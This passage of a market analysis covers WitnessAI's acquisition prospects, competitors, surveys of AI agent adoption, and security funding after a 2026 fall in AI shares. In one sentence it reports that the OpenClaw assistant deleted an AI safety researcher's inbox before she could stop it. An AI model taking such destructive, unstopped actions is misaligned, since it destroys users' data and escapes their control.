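These prices aren't typical. Only about one in six cybersecurity acquisitions has a disclosed price, and sellers have more reason to publicise a high one. Check Point paid just $15 million for Deepchecks, which Momentum Cyber also classes as an AI security company.

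Several of the most expensive startups, including SGNL, Astrix and Oasis, sell identity controls, which determine which accounts and permissions people and agents have. WitnessAI mainly reads and filters traffic. CalypsoAI, LayerX and AllTrue.ai, which have products closer to WitnessAI's, sold for between $126 million and $205 million.

A sale at LayerX's price would bring in 2.4 times the $85.5 million WitnessAI has raised. The January investors might still be disappointed, because if they received a 25% stake, they valued WitnessAI at $232 million, more than any of those three companies sold for. They presumably expect the company to become much larger before anyone buys it.

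The comparison with SurePath AI is less favorable to WitnessAI. GeekWire reports that SurePath had about 19 employees and had raised roughly $6 million when F5 bought it. WitnessAI's product may be much better, but SurePath built one with the same main functions on about a fourteenth of the money WitnessAI has raised.

### What this means for an independent company

WitnessAI now competes with some of the companies it relies on. Many of its customers send it traffic through gateways from Netskope, Zscaler or Palo Alto Networks. Palo Alto Networks sells its own agent controls, and a customer that already pays for its gateway may prefer to add those controls to its existing contract. Cato Networks, which also filters companies' network traffic, bought Aim Security, the company that found EchoLeak.

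PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) forecasts that companies will concentrate their security budgets on vendors with a full range of products. It includes Morningstar data showing that the number of security tools in use rose from 60 in 2018 to 79 in 2023 while the number of vendors fell from 16 to 12, which means companies were buying more tools from each vendor on average.

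In *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026), Forrester similarly expects most of the ten finalists in a security conference's startup competition to be acquired or built into larger products, because they solve narrow problems that fit existing platforms. WitnessAI wasn't a finalist and sells a broader product than most of them, but it has the same kinds of competitors.

There is still a case for security startups to stay independent. An AI developer's controls cover its own agents, and a gateway maker has little reason to support a rival's gateway well. WitnessAI works with several gateways and many models, which suits large companies that use products from many vendors. Cyera shows that a security startup can also become a buyer of other companies. It reached a valuation of $12 billion in June and raised another $400 million in September, according to *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding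 In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026).

A customer signing a long contract with WitnessAI should plan for the possibility that the company will be sold. For example, Palo Alto Networks might buy it and stop supporting Netskope's gateway. The customer could ask for the right to leave without penalty and take its logs.

### How many companies use agents

Surveys show that at the end of 2025, more organisations were testing AI agents than using them in everyday work. Forrester's fourth-quarter survey found that 50% of organisations were piloting agentic AI and 24% had it in production. In January 2026, Axios cited a McKinsey study in which about one in four respondents said their organisations were scaling agentic AI systems.

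The two figures are quite close, although "in production" and "scaling" may not mean the same thing. A bank with one agent that sorts support tickets has an agent in production but may see no need for a special security product. Neither Forrester's post nor Axios' article gives a sample size. Both surveys are at least about a year old, and adoption has probably grown since.

Axios (2026), reporting Straiker's round, said companies would deploy more than one billion agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies a 2025 total of about 25 million. Zenity used the same one-billion figure in the headline of its own announcement. The forecast depends heavily on what counts as an agent, since one employee's programming tool might start dozens in an afternoon.

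Some evidence suggests that companies don't know how many agents they have. Forrester describes a startup's pitch in which a Fortune 500 customer discovered more than 600 unknown agents. The startup was selling a way to find them, so it had an incentive to pick its most striking customer.

Accidents have also drawn attention to the problem. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that manages calendars, email and files, became popular in February 2026. Nolan reports that within weeks, researchers found more than 30,000 copies exposed on the internet, and that OpenClaw deleted the inbox of an AI safety researcher at Meta before she could stop it. Boards may approve a security purchase more quickly after hearing a story like that than after reading a survey.

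### After the fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026, but it is not yet clear that this has reduced funding for agent security. Most of the figures are too early to show an effect. Zorz's article appeared on 17 November, but its data ends in September. Cyera's extra $400 million and Rein's $25 million both came before the worst of the fall. Investors usually agree on a round's terms weeks before the company announces it, so even deals announced in November might reflect investors' earlier mood.

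Cybersecurity funding had already weakened in some ways. According to Momentum Cyber, companies closed 14% fewer financings in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and raised 29% less. Seed deals fell slightly in the second and third quarters. If funding is lower in the fourth quarter, the share prices may be only part of the reason.

Investors have also become more demanding. DataTribe, the investment firm that supplied the seed figures in Zorz's article, says a strong candidate for a Series A now has about $3 million in ARR, up from a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago. WitnessAI is past that stage, but its ARR is unknown and could be below $3 million if it grew from a very small base.

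The fall in share prices would probably affect WitnessAI most directly through its valuation. Momentum Cyber says leading AI security companies are valued at 15 to 20 times their revenue or more, while fast-growing listed cybersecurity companies were worth about 6 times theirs at the end of June. If investors valued WitnessAI at 15 times revenue in January and later at 6 times, the company would need two and a half times as much revenue to keep the same valuation. Lower share prices also make acquisitions harder for buyers that pay in shares.

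Listed cybersecurity companies don't simply follow the rest of the technology market, though. In the first half of 2026, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, rose 20%, while Momentum Cyber's group of fast-growing cybersecurity companies made no overall gain, so their shares had less of a recent rise to lose.

The effect on security budgets may take longer to appear, since many companies set them once a year. A company that cancels an agent project no longer needs to protect it, which would hurt WitnessAI's newer business. But the company's employees would still use chatbots, and monitoring that use was most of what WitnessAI sold when it raised the money.
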